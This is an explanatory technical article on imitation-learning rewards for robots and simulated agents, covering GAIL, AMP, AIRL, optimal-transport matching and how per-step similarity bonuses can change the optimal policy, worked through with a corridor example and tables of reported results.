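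### What an embedding must ignore and what it must keep

The agent's success depended heavily on the embedding. With checkpoints based on raw pixels, it reached about 17,000 points in Private Eye and made no progress in the other two games. A pixel comparison treats every part of the screen alike, so a shift in colour can outweigh the difference between holding a key and not.

The embedding has to discard differences between recordings that don't affect the task, such as colour, cropping and overlaid text, and keep whatever determines what should happen next. Aytar and colleagues found that their network responded to the player, the enemies and the inventory, but not to the moving sand in the background. The inventory is only a few pixels wide, but it shows whether the player still has to leave the room to fetch a key or is coming back through the same room with it. The networks trained on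 sound responded more strongly to the key, probably because picking it up makes a distinctive noise.

This difficulty is worse for robots that handle objects, because the object is often small and makes no sound. A video of a robot arm lifting a mug might have frames of 100 × 100 pixels, with the mug covering 100 of them. If an agent makes the same movement with an empty gripper, its image differs from the recording only where the mug should be and where it still stands, at most 200 pixels out of 10,000. If another agent does lift the mug, but in a slightly dimmer room, every pixel differs a little. A score based on the share of matching pixels would give the first agent at least 98% and the second 0%.

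Training an embedding does not automatically fix this. If the arm moves steadily throughout the video, a network could learn to predict the time between two frames from the arm's position alone. Nothing in its training would require it to represent the mug, and if it didn't, the empty gripper would earn every checkpoint. This case is hypothetical, but DeepMimic's ball-throwing character had a similar problem even without images. Its imitation score measured the body but not the ball or the target, and a character trained on that score alone missed 95% of the time.

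### Choices left to the designer

Any frame-by-frame score needs a rule for choosing which moment of the recording to use, a way of relating the agent's body to the recorded one, and a measure of distance between them. DeepMimic chooses the moment with a clock that runs at a steady rate. Peng and colleagues list this as a limitation because a character that stumbles can't take extra time to recover. Checkpoints let the agent vary its timing but not the order, and the designer still has to choose how far apart to place them and how many the agent may skip. Other methods drop the alignment and compare the agent's behaviour with the demonstrations as a whole.

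A recording may have to be adapted to the agent's body before training starts. Peng and colleagues transferred their clips to a simulated Atlas robot, nearly four times as heavy as their humanoid, by copying the joint rotations, and then trained a new policy. That policy earned 0.846 of the maximum for running. The humanoid's policy earned only 0.013 in the Atlas body, so the recording transferred to the new body but the learned actions did not. Luo and colleagues removed clips the robot could not perform, such as stair climbing and sitting, and *RedirectMimic* (2026) notes more generally that staying close to a reference can conflict with what is physically feasible.

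The measure of distance involves the most guesswork. Peng and colleagues say that they defined theirs by hand and that its weights need care, and Liao and colleagues set their tolerances by experiment. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (Amadio and Mingo Hoffman, 2026), the most systematic comparison here, varies six parts of a G1 training system one at a time, including how much recent history the policy sees. It gives every variant the same reward, so it doesn't show how much these weights and tolerances matter.

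In their comparison with an outside system, TWIST2, which system tracked better depended on the measure. They trained both systems on the same 11,151 motions. TWIST2 placed the main parts of the body 10% more accurately, but its error in their orientation was 51% larger and its error in joint angles was 38% larger.

A policy can also score well on tracking but lack abilities that no reward term measures. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman hung weights from the real robot's hand while it held a fixed pose. At 4 kg, the elbow moved by 15.5° under the ordinary policy, compared with 6.6° under a policy trained with random forces applied to the robot's hands. In simulation without loads, the two policies had tracked almost equally well.

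An embedding replaces the hand-written list of joints and positions, but the designer must choose a similarity threshold. Aytar and colleagues set it at 0.5 for their own embedding and found that 0.92 worked best for raw pixels. A learned model can also supply the recording, as in *Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Stochastic Motion Tokenization* (2026), which generates new reference motions and scores the robot against them with a weighted sum of exponentials similar to DeepMimic's.

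## Scoring the agent by how well its behaviour matches the demonstrations as a whole

Frame-by-frame scoring becomes awkward when there are many recordings. If one clip shows a person walking and another shows a person running, the program needs a rule for which clip the agent should follow at each moment, and a clock like DeepMimic's doesn't provide one. The alternative is to compare all the states the agent visits over its episodes with all the states in the demonstrations. The agent scores well if it visits much the same states as the demonstrator, about as often.

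*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) describes a policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted frequency of each state-action pair under that policy. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so an agent that matched the demonstrator's exactly would act exactly like the demonstrator. An exact match to a handful of recordings is undesirable, however, because the agent would have to avoid every state that the recordings happen to miss. Practical methods look for a close match and differ mainly in how they measure closeness.

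### Rewards from a discriminator

Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, measures closeness with a discriminator. This is a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a number D between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the pair came from the demonstrations and not from the agent. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its pairs.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that D rises on the demonstrations' pairs and falls on the agent's.
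3. Give the agent a reward of −log(1 − D) for each of its pairs, and improve the policy slightly by reinforcement learning.

Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels, with D near 1 for the agent, but the reward is the same. A pair with D = 0.1 earns 0.105, one with D = 0.5 earns 0.693 and one with D = 0.9 earns 2.303. The reward is never negative, and this alone gives the agent a reason to prolong an episode.

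The corridor task shows how this reward changes during training. The demonstration takes the long corridor. Suppose the agent takes it in one episode out of ten and the short one in the rest, always walking straight. Ignoring discounting, each of the six moves on the long route makes up 1/6 of the demonstration and 1/42 of the agent's moves. The best possible discriminator outputs the demonstration's share divided by the sum of the two shares, which is 7/8 for each of these moves.

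| Share of episodes in the long corridor | D for a long-corridor move | Reward for a long-corridor move | Reward for a short-corridor move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.875 | 2.08 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.625 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.69 | not visited |

As the agent gets better at imitating, it receives less reward for each correct move, until D is 0.5 for everything it does. With an ideal discriminator, the loop reduces the difference between the two occupancy measures, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when the two are identical.

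Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations from agents that they had trained on the task reward. On the hardest task, making a humanoid run, GAIL matched the demonstrator's performance with every size of dataset. Behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy the recorded actions, never got above 60% of that performance. GAIL needed few demonstrations and no written reward, but it took about as many steps in the simulator as the demonstrators had taken to learn from the task reward.

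### Motion priors

Motion-capture clips contain no actions, so a discriminator for them has to judge something else. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, short for Adversarial Motion Priors, give it two successive states of a simulated character, described by joint rotations, velocities and the positions of the hands and feet. They train its output towards 1 on the clips and −1 on the agent's motion, and the reward is

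r = max[0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²]

The reward is 1 when D = 1, 0.75 when D = 0 and 0 when D = −1. An ideal discriminator outputs 0 everywhere once the agent's motion is indistinguishable from the demonstrations, so a perfect imitator earns 0.75 per step. AMP adds this reward to a task reward, weighting each by 0.5.

Nobody has to choose a clip for the agent to follow. In one task, a character learned to walk up to a target and then punch it, although the dataset had only separate clips of walking and punching. In another task, it had to move at speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second. With 56 clips of walking, jogging and running, it changed gait to suit the speed and earned 0.90 of the maximum task return. With only walking clips, it earned 0.46 because it kept walking when the task required running. The gaps in the demonstrations limited its speed even though half the reward came from the task.

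Removing the clock makes the imitation somewhat less accurate. Peng and colleagues compared AMP with DeepMimic on 20 single motions, stretching the recordings in time to align them with the character's motion before measuring the error. DeepMimic was closer on 18 of them. For walking, the average joint was 1.8 cm out of place with DeepMimic and 3.0 cm with AMP. For a backflip, the errors were 7.6 cm and 15.0 cm. On the front flip, AMP's character tended to shuffle forwards without flipping. A DeepMimic-style system can end an episode when the pose departs too far from the current frame of the recording, but AMP can't do this because it has no current frame to compare against. When the discriminator's input left out velocities, a character that was supposed to roll across the ground could end up holding a single pose instead.

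AMP can also lead to mode collapse, in which the policy leaves much of a large dataset unlearned. A policy that reproduces a few of the clips very well may already be hard to distinguish from the demonstrations, so learning the rest would add little reward.

### When the agent is too easy to recognise

A discriminator helps least at the start of training, when the agent usually behaves nothing like the demonstrator. A typical discriminator computes a raw score x and converts it to D = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If the agent improves its motion enough to raise x from −10 to −8, its reward under GAIL's formula rises from 0.00005 to 0.0003, a change that would be hard to detect amid the ordinary variation between episodes.

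Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how common each state is in the two distributions. If the agent never visits any of the demonstrator's states, the divergence is the same however near or far the agent's states are from them. In the corridor task, an agent that only ever takes the short corridor earns 0 for every move, whether that corridor is next to the recorded one or far away from it.

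AMP's formula avoids the squashing, so raising D from −1 to −0.9 lifts the reward from 0 to about 0.1. Peng and colleagues also penalise the discriminator for steep changes in its output around the recorded motions, because these can push the agent past the motion it should copy. This penalty mattered most among the components they removed in tests. Neither the formula nor the penalty helps if the discriminator still gives −1 to everything the agent does.

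### AIRL and the hidden potential

A trained GAIL discriminator can't serve as the reward for a new agent, because by the end of training it outputs 0.5 everywhere. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduces AIRL, which aims to learn a reward that can be reused even after the environment changes. The invariance theorem makes this difficult. Potential-based shaping doesn't change what an optimal demonstrator does, so watching one can't reveal whether the demonstrator's reward contains a shaping term.

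The extra term does no harm until the environment changes. In the middle cell of the short corridor, the best available return V* is 0.9. With V* as the potential, the shaped reward there is 0 for going forward, −0.09 for staying and −0.171 for going back. Suppose a learned reward attaches these numbers to the three actions, and a technician later rewires the robot so that "forward" moves it back. The learned reward is still highest for "forward", so the agent moves away from the goal. A reward for being at the goal would still be correct after the rewiring.

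AIRL therefore gives the potential a place of its own inside the discriminator:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),  with  f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, and g and h are neural networks trained together. The agent's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). After training, the designer keeps g as the reward and discards h.

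g depends only on the state because, if it also depended on the action, it could absorb the shaping meant for h. Fu and colleagues prove that if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state and the transition rules meet a further technical condition, then g converges to the true reward plus a constant and h to the demonstrator's value function plus a constant. In that case, h is a version of the potential that Ng, Harada and Russell had singled out as especially good. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, AIRL imitated about as well as GAIL when the environment stayed the same and did far better when it changed.

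*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes the recovered reward as correct "up to a constant". In a task that ends, such as the corridor task, such a constant can make waiting earn more reward than finishing. AIRL also uses its potential to clean up a reward inferred from demonstrations, rather than to protect a task reward written by a designer, as ordinary shaping does.

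### The cheapest matching

Optimal transport measures how far apart two collections are by the least total effort needed to move one onto the other. An agent that never visits a demonstrated state can still find out that it is getting closer. The designer supplies a cost c(i, j) for matching frame i of the agent's episode to frame j of the demonstration, for example the distance between them. In the standard form, which Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) set out in *ARMADA*, the program chooses weights μ(i, j), none of them negative, to minimise the sum of c(i, j)μ(i, j). With n agent frames and m demonstration frames, the weights for each agent frame must add up to 1/n and those for each demonstration frame to 1/m. Agent frame i then earns

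r(i) = −Σⱼ c(i, j) μ(i, j)

Suppose a robot must press three buttons from left to right to open a door. The buttons are at 0, 10 and 20 cm, and the demonstration has one frame with the hand over each. The agent's hand is at 2, 11 and 14 cm in its three frames. The table gives the distances in centimetres, with the matching that has the smallest total distance in bold.

| Agent's hand | Button at 0 | Button at 10 | Button at 20 |
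|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | **2** | 8 | 18 |
| 11 cm | 11 | **1** | 9 |
| 14 cm | 14 | 4 | **6** |

There are six ways to pair the frames one to one, with total distances of 9, 15, 25, 31, 33 and 33. The smallest total is 9. Each match has a weight of 1/3, so the rewards for the three frames are −0.67, −0.33 and −2, which add up to −3.

The last frame is nearer to the middle button, but it is matched to the button at 20 cm because an earlier frame fits the middle one better and every button needs a match. This requirement also stops an agent from collecting reward by staying in one recorded state. A hand held over the middle button for all three frames would earn −6.67, whereas it would get a perfect score if each frame were compared only with the nearest recorded frame.

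A frame's reward also depends on the rest of the episode. In *FOCUS*, Cândido Ramos, Blondé and colleagues (2026) point out that a later action can change an earlier reward, so a network that estimates returns from the current state can only approximate them. For long recordings, programs usually approximate the matching with Sinkhorn's algorithm, a fast method that spreads each frame's weight over several partners.

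Matching costs can help show whether a robot is succeeding. Yu and colleagues used them as a failure alarm on a physical robot arm, comparing features of its camera images with 50 demonstrations per task. Across four tasks, including folding a towel and pouring marbles, the average of the alarm's accuracy on failed attempts and its accuracy on successful ones was nearly 95%. This is encouraging for using matching costs as rewards, but rewards face the added risk that a policy trained to lower the cost may learn to do so without doing the task. The policies that Yu and colleagues monitored learned by imitation and were not trained to lower the matching cost.

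### The right states in the wrong order

Suppose the robot presses the three buttons accurately, but from right to left. Its hand visits 20, 10 and 0 cm, so every frame can be paired with an identical demonstration frame and the total cost is 0, even though the door stays shut. Zhu and colleagues call the collection used in plain matching a "bag of states", which records the states the agent visited but not when it visited them.

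How much this matters depends on what the state includes. If the state recorded which buttons the robot had already pressed, the reversed run would pass through different states from the demonstration and get a worse score. The problem is worst when the state is a pose or camera image that looks the same before and after a step of the task.

One remedy is to match pairs of successive frames. The demonstration's pairs are then (0, 10) and (10, 20), and the reversed run's are (20, 10) and (10, 0). If the distance between two pairs is the distance between their first frames plus the distance between their second frames, every possible match has a distance of 20, so the reversed run earns −20 in total while a correct run still earns 0. However, pairs only capture local order, so an agent that did the second half of a long job before the first half would have wrong pairs only where the two halves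 meet.

Another remedy forbids matches between frames that are far apart in time. If each of the agent's frames may match only demonstration frames at most one step earlier or later, the reversed run has a total distance of 40, so it earns −13.3. Zhu and colleagues list such restricted matchings among the ways to take time into account, along with comparing whole windows of frames. The restriction brings back some of the clock's rigidity. A limit of zero steps is equivalent to the clock, and with any narrow limit, if the agent pauses to recover its balance, its correct later frames may have no permitted match.

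Cândido Ramos and colleagues compare a short window of the agent's motion with several segments drawn at random from the demonstrations, and give more weight to the segments that match more closely. The agent doesn't have to be at any particular point in the recording. They acknowledge that the matching is only local and can favour fragments, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent performs the whole behaviour in order. This matters little for a repeating motion such as walking, which is all they tested.

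### Transport against a discriminator

*Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested transport against AMP on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Its method, FMP, matches the robot's recent motion to the demonstration, ten frames at a time. It then trains a network to score any stretch of motion, using both the robot's motion and points along the paths from that motion to its matches in the demonstration. The score is meant to keep rising along these paths, including in regions the robot hasn't yet reached. Before each policy update, FMP rescales the scores by their median and spread, so the rewards still differ when all the motion is poor.

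Each agent had 50 million steps to learn to walk from one clip and received no reward for speed. Some agents started each episode in a pose from the demonstration, and others started in the robot's default standing pose. Leg movement is the leg joints' range of motion as a share of their range in the demonstration.

| Start of episode | Reward | Forward speed | Leg movement | Falls in 1,024 episodes |
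|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration pose | FMP | 0.727 m/s | 112% | 0 |
| Demonstration pose | AMP | 0.478 m/s | 104% | 3 |
| Demonstration pose | Averaged target | 0 | 2.5% | 3 |
| Default pose | FMP | 0.338 m/s | 75% | 129 |
| Default pose | AMP | 0 | 3% | 0 |
| Default pose | Averaged target | 0 | 14% | 0 |

From the default pose, AMP's robot stood almost still for the full ten seconds, as one would expect if the discriminator could identify all of its behaviour as the agent's. Zou and colleagues do not attribute the result to this effect alone. They trained each agent once, on one clip and only in simulation, so the size of the gap could easily change. In their ablations, a version without training along the paths walked faster than FMP from the demonstration poses (0.776 m/s) but reached only 0.047 m/s from the default pose. Training along the paths seems to help mainly when the agent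 starts far from the demonstrations.

Transport can also fail, as the version with an averaged target shows. It matched the robot's motion to many recorded frames and rewarded the robot for approaching their average. Averaging a frame with the left leg forward and one with the right leg forward gives a body with its legs together. Zou and colleagues calculated that averaging removed 87% to 90% of the leg velocity, and the robots trained this way stood still.

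FOCUS reports stronger results, but they don't come from the reward alone. It also uses a differentiable simulator, which can calculate how a small change in an action would alter the states that follow. On four walking and running tasks, with six training runs each, one of its two transport versions had the highest average task return at the end of the allotted experience. On a humanoid with 152 simulated muscles, both versions approached the demonstrator's performance, while every method that didn't use the simulator's derivatives stayed far below. When Cândido Ramos and colleagues kept their reward but switched to ordinary reinforcement learning, performance was worse on all four tasks. The fairest test of the matching itself replaced it with a direct frame-by-frame distance and changed nothing else. Both transport versions outperformed this one on every task.

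### Rescaling the reward

A matching cost L can be very large early in training and nearly constant later, which makes it awkward to use directly as a reward, so designers rescale it. FOCUS tries −L, exp(−L) and −log(1 − exp(−L)), the last with a tiny constant inside the logarithm to keep it finite. All three rank single frames identically, since a lower cost always gives a higher reward, but Cândido Ramos and colleagues note that they may rank whole trajectories differently because the agent maximises a sum of rewards.

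For example, trajectory A might match two frames moderately well, with a cost of 1 each, while trajectory B matches one almost perfectly, at 0.1, and the other badly, at 2.5.

| Reward per frame | Total for A | Total for B | Better trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| −L | −2 | −2.6 | A |
| exp(−L) | 0.736 | 0.987 | B |
| −log(1 − exp(−L)) | 0.917 | 2.438 | B |

When a frame's score falls exponentially with its error, a bad frame can lose at most 1 point, however large the error, so an agent may score well by perfecting the easy frames and giving up on a hard one. DeepMimic uses scores of this kind, which may partly explain why a character that only hopped backwards earned nearly as much as one that did the backflip.

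Two discriminator rewards can also rank individual steps the same way but whole trajectories differently. GAIL's −log(1 − D) and AIRL's log D − log(1 − D) both rise with the discriminator's output D. A trajectory with D = 0.5 on both steps totals 1.39 under GAIL's formula and 0 under AIRL's. One with D = 0.05 and then 0.9 totals 2.35 under GAIL's and −0.75 under AIRL's, so it counts as the better imitation only under GAIL's.

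In FOCUS's own tests, no single rescaling was best in every case. The exponential gave a higher average task return than the logarithm on three of the four tasks when the cost was the straight-line distance between states, but the logarithm did better on all four when the cost was based on the angle between them.

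## How a per-step similarity bonus changes the best policy

Most systems give the agent a similarity score at every step, on top of any task reward, whether the score comes from a clock, a discriminator or a matching. The score is therefore a direct bonus and can change which policy is best. The corridor task is small enough to show exactly when this happens.

The only demonstration goes through the long corridor. Suppose the agent earns a bonus β each time it enters a non-terminal state on the demonstration, meaning the start or any of the long corridor's five cells. Staying in such a state counts as entering it again. The agent earns no bonus for entering the short corridor's three cells.

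An agent that walks straight through the long corridor enters a demonstrated cell on each of its first five moves, so its bonuses add up to

β(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656) = 4.095β

and its return is 0.590 + 4.095β. The short route still returns 0.729. An agent that stays on demonstrated states forever earns β / (1 − 0.9) = 10β. The long route overtakes the short one when

0.590 + 4.095β > 0.729, or β > 0.1385 / 4.095 ≈ 0.034

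and never finishing overtakes the long route when

10β > 0.590 + 4.095β, or β > 0.590 / 5.905 = 0.1

The second limit also follows from the choice in the last cell of the long corridor, where entering the goal brings 1 and staying put brings 10β.

| Behaviour from the start | β = 0.02 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | **0.729** | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Long corridor | 0.672 | **0.795** | 1.410 |
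| Stay on demonstrated states forever | 0.2 | 0.5 | **2** |

Once β passes 0.123, even an agent standing next to the goal in the short corridor would do better to walk back to the start and stay there.

These limits are low. At the first one, the bonus for a step is about a thirtieth of the goal reward, and with γ = 0.99 the limits fall to about 0.004 and 0.01. A β below the first limit keeps the short route optimal but doesn't help the agent find it, because on the first move the agent earns β for stepping into the long corridor or staying at the start, and nothing for stepping into the short corridor.

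### The demonstrator's level as a ceiling

With β between 0.034 and 0.1, the agent reaches the goal every time and collects 81% of the best possible task return, the same as the demonstrator. More training won't improve on this, because the demonstrated route is the optimal policy with the bonus included. A designer who didn't know about the short corridor wouldn't notice a problem.

Giving the bonus for each demonstrated cell only once per episode, as Aytar and colleagues did with their video checkpoints, would remove the gain from standing still. The limit of 0.034 would stay the same, because the long route enters each cell only once.

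In the corridor task, the bonus has no effect on the best policy until it passes a threshold. In many robot tasks, the policy can change by tiny amounts, so even a small bonus can shift the best policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance* (Jing, Ma and colleagues, 2019) considers an agent that maximises its task return minus a penalty for its distance from the demonstrations. A very small change to the best policy for the task barely reduces the return, because the return is level at its peak. If the demonstrator was imperfect, the same change can bring the agent noticeably closer to the demonstrations. The agent then benefits from the change however small the weight on the penalty, and ends up somewhere between the best policy for the task and the demonstrator's policy.

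How far it falls short depends on the weight on the similarity bonus. In *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations*, Kang, Jie and Feng (2018) gave their agents a single recording from a deliberately undertrained policy. On Mountain Car, the recorded attempt took 165 steps to get up the hill. GAIL, which ignores the task reward, only matched the recording. Kang and colleagues' own method combines the similarity reward with a reward of 1 for reaching the top, and its agents needed only about 98 steps. A mixed reward can still limit an agent to what its demonstrations show, as with the AMP character that kept walking because it had only walking clips.

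### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

In the corridor task, the agent collects more reward by waiting because the bonus is positive and stops at the goal. Discriminator rewards have the same problem in a less obvious form. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a three-state task. The demonstrator goes from the first state to the second, then to the goal. The agent can do the same, but it can also step back from the second state to the first.

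Suppose the agent steps back once before finishing. Its four moves are then the first move twice, the backward move once and the final move once. The first move makes up half of the demonstration and half of the agent's behaviour, so an ideal discriminator gives it D = 0.5, and GAIL's formula pays −log(1 − 0.5) = 0.693. The final move makes up half of the demonstration but only a quarter of the agent's behaviour, so D = 2/3 and the reward is 1.099. The backward move never occurs in the demonstration and earns 0. With γ = 0.99, these rewards give

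direct route: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78

one loop first: 0.693 + 0 + 0.980 × 0.693 + 0.970 × 1.099 = 2.44

so the agent does better by going round the loop. For the direct route to win, the reward for the first move would have to be less than about 2% of the reward for the last, and here it is 63%. Retraining the discriminator doesn't remove the incentive. However many times the agent loops, the first move still makes up half of its moves, so it goes on earning 0.693 each time.

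GAIL's reward is never negative, so it favours long episodes whatever the discriminator has learned. Another common formula, log D, is never positive, so it favours short ones. AIRL's log D − log(1 − D) can take either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's behaviour from the demonstrations, so nearly all the rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then commonly learn to end the episode early to avoid more negative rewards.

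They tested how well an agent could perform using only the sign of the reward. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, they replaced the discriminator with a constant output of 0.5, so that every step earned the same positive reward. The agent had no demonstrations and no information about hopping. It still reached a return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and beat behavioural cloning. On a task that mostly requires staying upright, an imitation method's good score may therefore have little to do with imitation. *TAD* (2026) ran a similar control while fine-tuning a model that controls a robot from images and instructions. With random noise in place of the discriminator's reward, success during training still peaked at 42%. The policy trained on noise was never evaluated separately, so the peak may have been luck, which is the kind of effect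 such a control is meant to detect.

Tasks that reward speed show the bias in the other direction. Kostrikov and colleagues had a simulated Kuka arm reach a block as quickly as possible in one task and push one block up against another in a second task. With GAIL's positive reward and 600 human demonstrations, the agent completely failed to reproduce the demonstrated behaviour.

Their fix is to let the discriminator judge the end of an episode as well. Ordinarily the agent receives nothing after a terminal state. Kostrikov and colleagues add an extra number to the state, set to 1 after the episode ends and 0 before, and extend both the demonstrations and the agent's episodes with this "finished" state. The discriminator then learns a reward for being finished, and the return at the last step T becomes

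R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γr(finished) + γ²r(finished) + …

If the demonstrator finishes the task and the agent delays, the finished state resembles the demonstrator's behaviour and earns a high reward. With this change, the agent quickly learned both Kuka tasks. Adding the discounted sum of all later finished-state rewards in one step, as γr(finished)/(1 − γ), is equivalent in theory but was much less stable in practice.

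In the corridor task, the fix would pay β on entering the goal and on every later step. The long route would then return 0.590 + 10β, which is always more than the 10β for never finishing, so β would no longer have an upper limit. The short route would return 0.729 + 7.29β, because its bonuses begin only on the fourth move. The long route still beats the short one once β exceeds 0.051. The fix therefore removes the reward for delay and slightly raises the β at which the agent prefers the demonstrator's long route, but above that value the agent still does no better than the demonstrator.

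### Far from every demonstration

A similarity bonus gives little guidance to an agent that is far from the recording. In the middle cell of the short corridor, going forward, going back and staying all earn a bonus of 0. In the first cell, the bonus differs between moves, but it is largest for going back to the start.

Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewarding DINO* that a reward model trained only on successful recordings ties the reward to one solution of the task, and that its output is undefined in states the recordings don't cover. An agent that starts from scratch spends its early training in those states. The paper also describes an expert that closes a drawer by first moving the arm away from it. A model that learned its reward from this expert would encourage every agent to begin by moving away, even one whose arm was already in a good position to push.

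Krack and colleagues instead train a model on both expert and random movements, scored by a hand-written reward function. Even so, the model puts the frames of expert episodes in the right order much more reliably than those of random episodes, where the true rewards are close together. The approach needs a working reward function, which designers often lack. Krack and colleagues compare their model with hand-written and sparse rewards but not with a similarity reward, so their case against similarity rests on argument alone.

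### Mixing at a fixed weight

The simplest remedy is to keep the bonus and choose its weight carefully. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Diverse Visuomotor Skills*, trained a simulated robot arm with the reward

r = λ r_GAIL + (1 − λ) r_task

and set λ to 0.5. The arm saw its surroundings through a camera and had six tasks, such as stacking blocks, pouring from a mug and sorting toys into boxes. A person recorded 30 demonstrations of each, which took less than half an hour per task.

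The mixed reward gave the highest average return on all six tasks, though on block lifting the task reward alone did about as well. On the other five, the mixed reward did much better than either the task reward or GAIL alone. The agents trained with only one of these also started many of their episodes from demonstrated states, so the advantage came from the reward and not from better starting points. The trained agents outscored the human demonstrators, who had found the arm awkward to control. On block stacking, any λ from 0.3 to 0.7 worked well.

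In a task that required clearing two blocks off a table, the agent trained on both imitation and task rewards at first learned more slowly than the agent trained on the task reward alone, because the imitation reward conflicted with the task reward. It eventually found a strategy that no demonstrator had used, and then outperformed the other agent.

Zhu and colleagues also left the arm out of the discriminator's input, which included only features such as the positions of the objects relative to each other and to the gripper. When they included the arm's full state, the agents learned to lift the block but not to stack it. Leaving out the arm presumably also makes the demonstrator's skill less of a limit on the agent's performance, since the agent can move its arm differently without losing reward, provided the objects end up in similar places.

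The effect of setting λ to 0.5 depends on the sizes of the two rewards. In the corridor task, with a bonus of 1 for each demonstrated state, λ = 0.5 is equivalent to β = 1, ten times the level at which the agent stops finishing. The short route is optimal only if λ is below about 0.033. In Zhu and colleagues' tasks, the task reward depended on the stage reached, so an agent that completed the last stage presumably kept collecting the highest reward and had less to gain from stalling.

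A fixed weight doesn't guarantee that the task's best policy stays the best, and it doesn't always speed up learning. When *TAD* added the task reward to its discriminator reward at a weight of 0.5 and updated the discriminator more often, the success rate in a single run was 26.6%, close to the model's rate after supervised training.

### Reducing the weight during training

DAPG adds a demonstration term to the policy update and shrinks it as training goes on. The survey *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (2023) explains that the agent needs the demonstrations most at the start of training, when it knows least. At that stage, the demonstrated actions are at least as good as the agent's own. Once the agent is as good as the demonstrator, the term would only bias it.

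The same schedule works for a similarity bonus. In the corridor task, if β starts at 0.08 and halves twice, it reaches 0.02, where the short route is best again. When β reaches zero, the agent trains on the task reward alone, so the policies that are optimal for the task are optimal in training too.

Many schedules never lower the imitation weight to zero. *UniBYD* (2025) holds it steady while the success rate is low, then lowers it to a minimum that has almost no influence. *EaDex* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) also sets a lower bound. Whether a small remaining weight is harmless depends on the task. In the corridor task, a floor of 0.02 is low enough but 0.04 is too high. On a real task, the designer doesn't know the threshold.

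Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of simulated robot hands to open a box, a waffle iron and a mixer. Their demonstrations came from one depth camera filming a person's hands, so they were easy to collect but noisy. The system scales down the imitation weights only when the hands have been making good contact with the object and episodes have been lasting long enough, and it waits between reductions. The task reward for moving the object along its planned path remains, so only the imitation of the hands fades. Across three types of hand and three objects, with three training runs each, the average success rate was 36.5%, compared with 23.5% when the weights stayed fixed. Nothing else differed between the two conditions, so this is fairly direct evidence that a permanent bonus for imitating noisy recordings limits an agent's performance.

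Removing the bonus makes the short corridor optimal again, but it doesn't ensure that the agent learns to take it. An agent trained with β = 0.08 has learned to take the long corridor and has had little reason to try the short one. If its policy is almost deterministic by the time β reaches zero, it may never try the short corridor often enough to discover that it is better. Reducing β earlier leaves more exploration for after the bonus is gone, but gives the agent less guidance.

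### Penalties and constraints

Designers can also leave the reward for each step alone and limit how far the policy as a whole strays from the demonstrations. Kang and colleagues subtract a penalty from the return:

maximise (task return) − λ × (Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's and the demonstrator's occupancy measures)

In practice they estimate the divergence with a discriminator, which turns the penalty back into a per-step reward. The agent receives r − λ log(1 − D), where D is high for the demonstrator's pairs, as in GAIL above. This is a fixed mix of the task reward and GAIL's reward, and it also favours long episodes. That bias probably did little harm in their experiments, because most of the tasks involved walking, hopping or balancing, where lasting longer is good.

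On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the one recorded demonstration had a return of 1,701. Kang and colleagues' agent received only a reward of 1 for each unit of distance forward and reached 7,687, while an agent trained on the full, dense reward reached 6,717. Their theory explains only part of this result. It shows that following the demonstrator helps while the demonstrator's actions are better than the agent's by some fixed margin. That assumption almost certainly no longer holds once a policy scores four times as much as its demonstration.

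Jing and colleagues replace the penalty with a constraint:

maximise (task return), subject to (distance from the demonstrations) ≤ d

When the agent is further than the limit d from the demonstrations, it learns to move closer to them. Within the limit, the demonstrations have no effect, and the agent learns from the task reward alone. So if the best policy for the task lies within the limit, it remains the best policy. A penalty doesn't guarantee this, because it keeps pushing the agent towards the demonstrations however close it gets.

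The effect of the constraint depends on its limit, d. The short route in the corridor task has one move from the start and three from cells outside the demonstration. A limit that allows at most half of the agent's moves to begin outside demonstrated states would rule out always taking that route, even though it is optimal. A limit of 75% would permit it but give an untrained agent very little guidance. Jing and colleagues found the same difficulty on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. With a large d, the demonstrations had almost no effect on exploration, while a very small d reduced final performance. They therefore start with a small d and multiply it by slightly more than 1 after each update. Because d grows without bound, the constraint eventually has no effect, much like a bonus that fades to zero.

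The experiments tested the methods with one imperfect demonstration and sparse rewards. The table gives average returns on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, measured with the original dense reward.

| Source of learning | Return on Ant |
|---|---|
| The demonstration itself | 1,942 |
| Sparse task reward only | −2,333 |
| Imitation only | 968 |
| Task reward with a fixed penalty | −3,711 |
| Task reward with a fading penalty | −117 |
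| Kang and colleagues' method | −69 |
| Task reward with a widening constraint | 2,646 |

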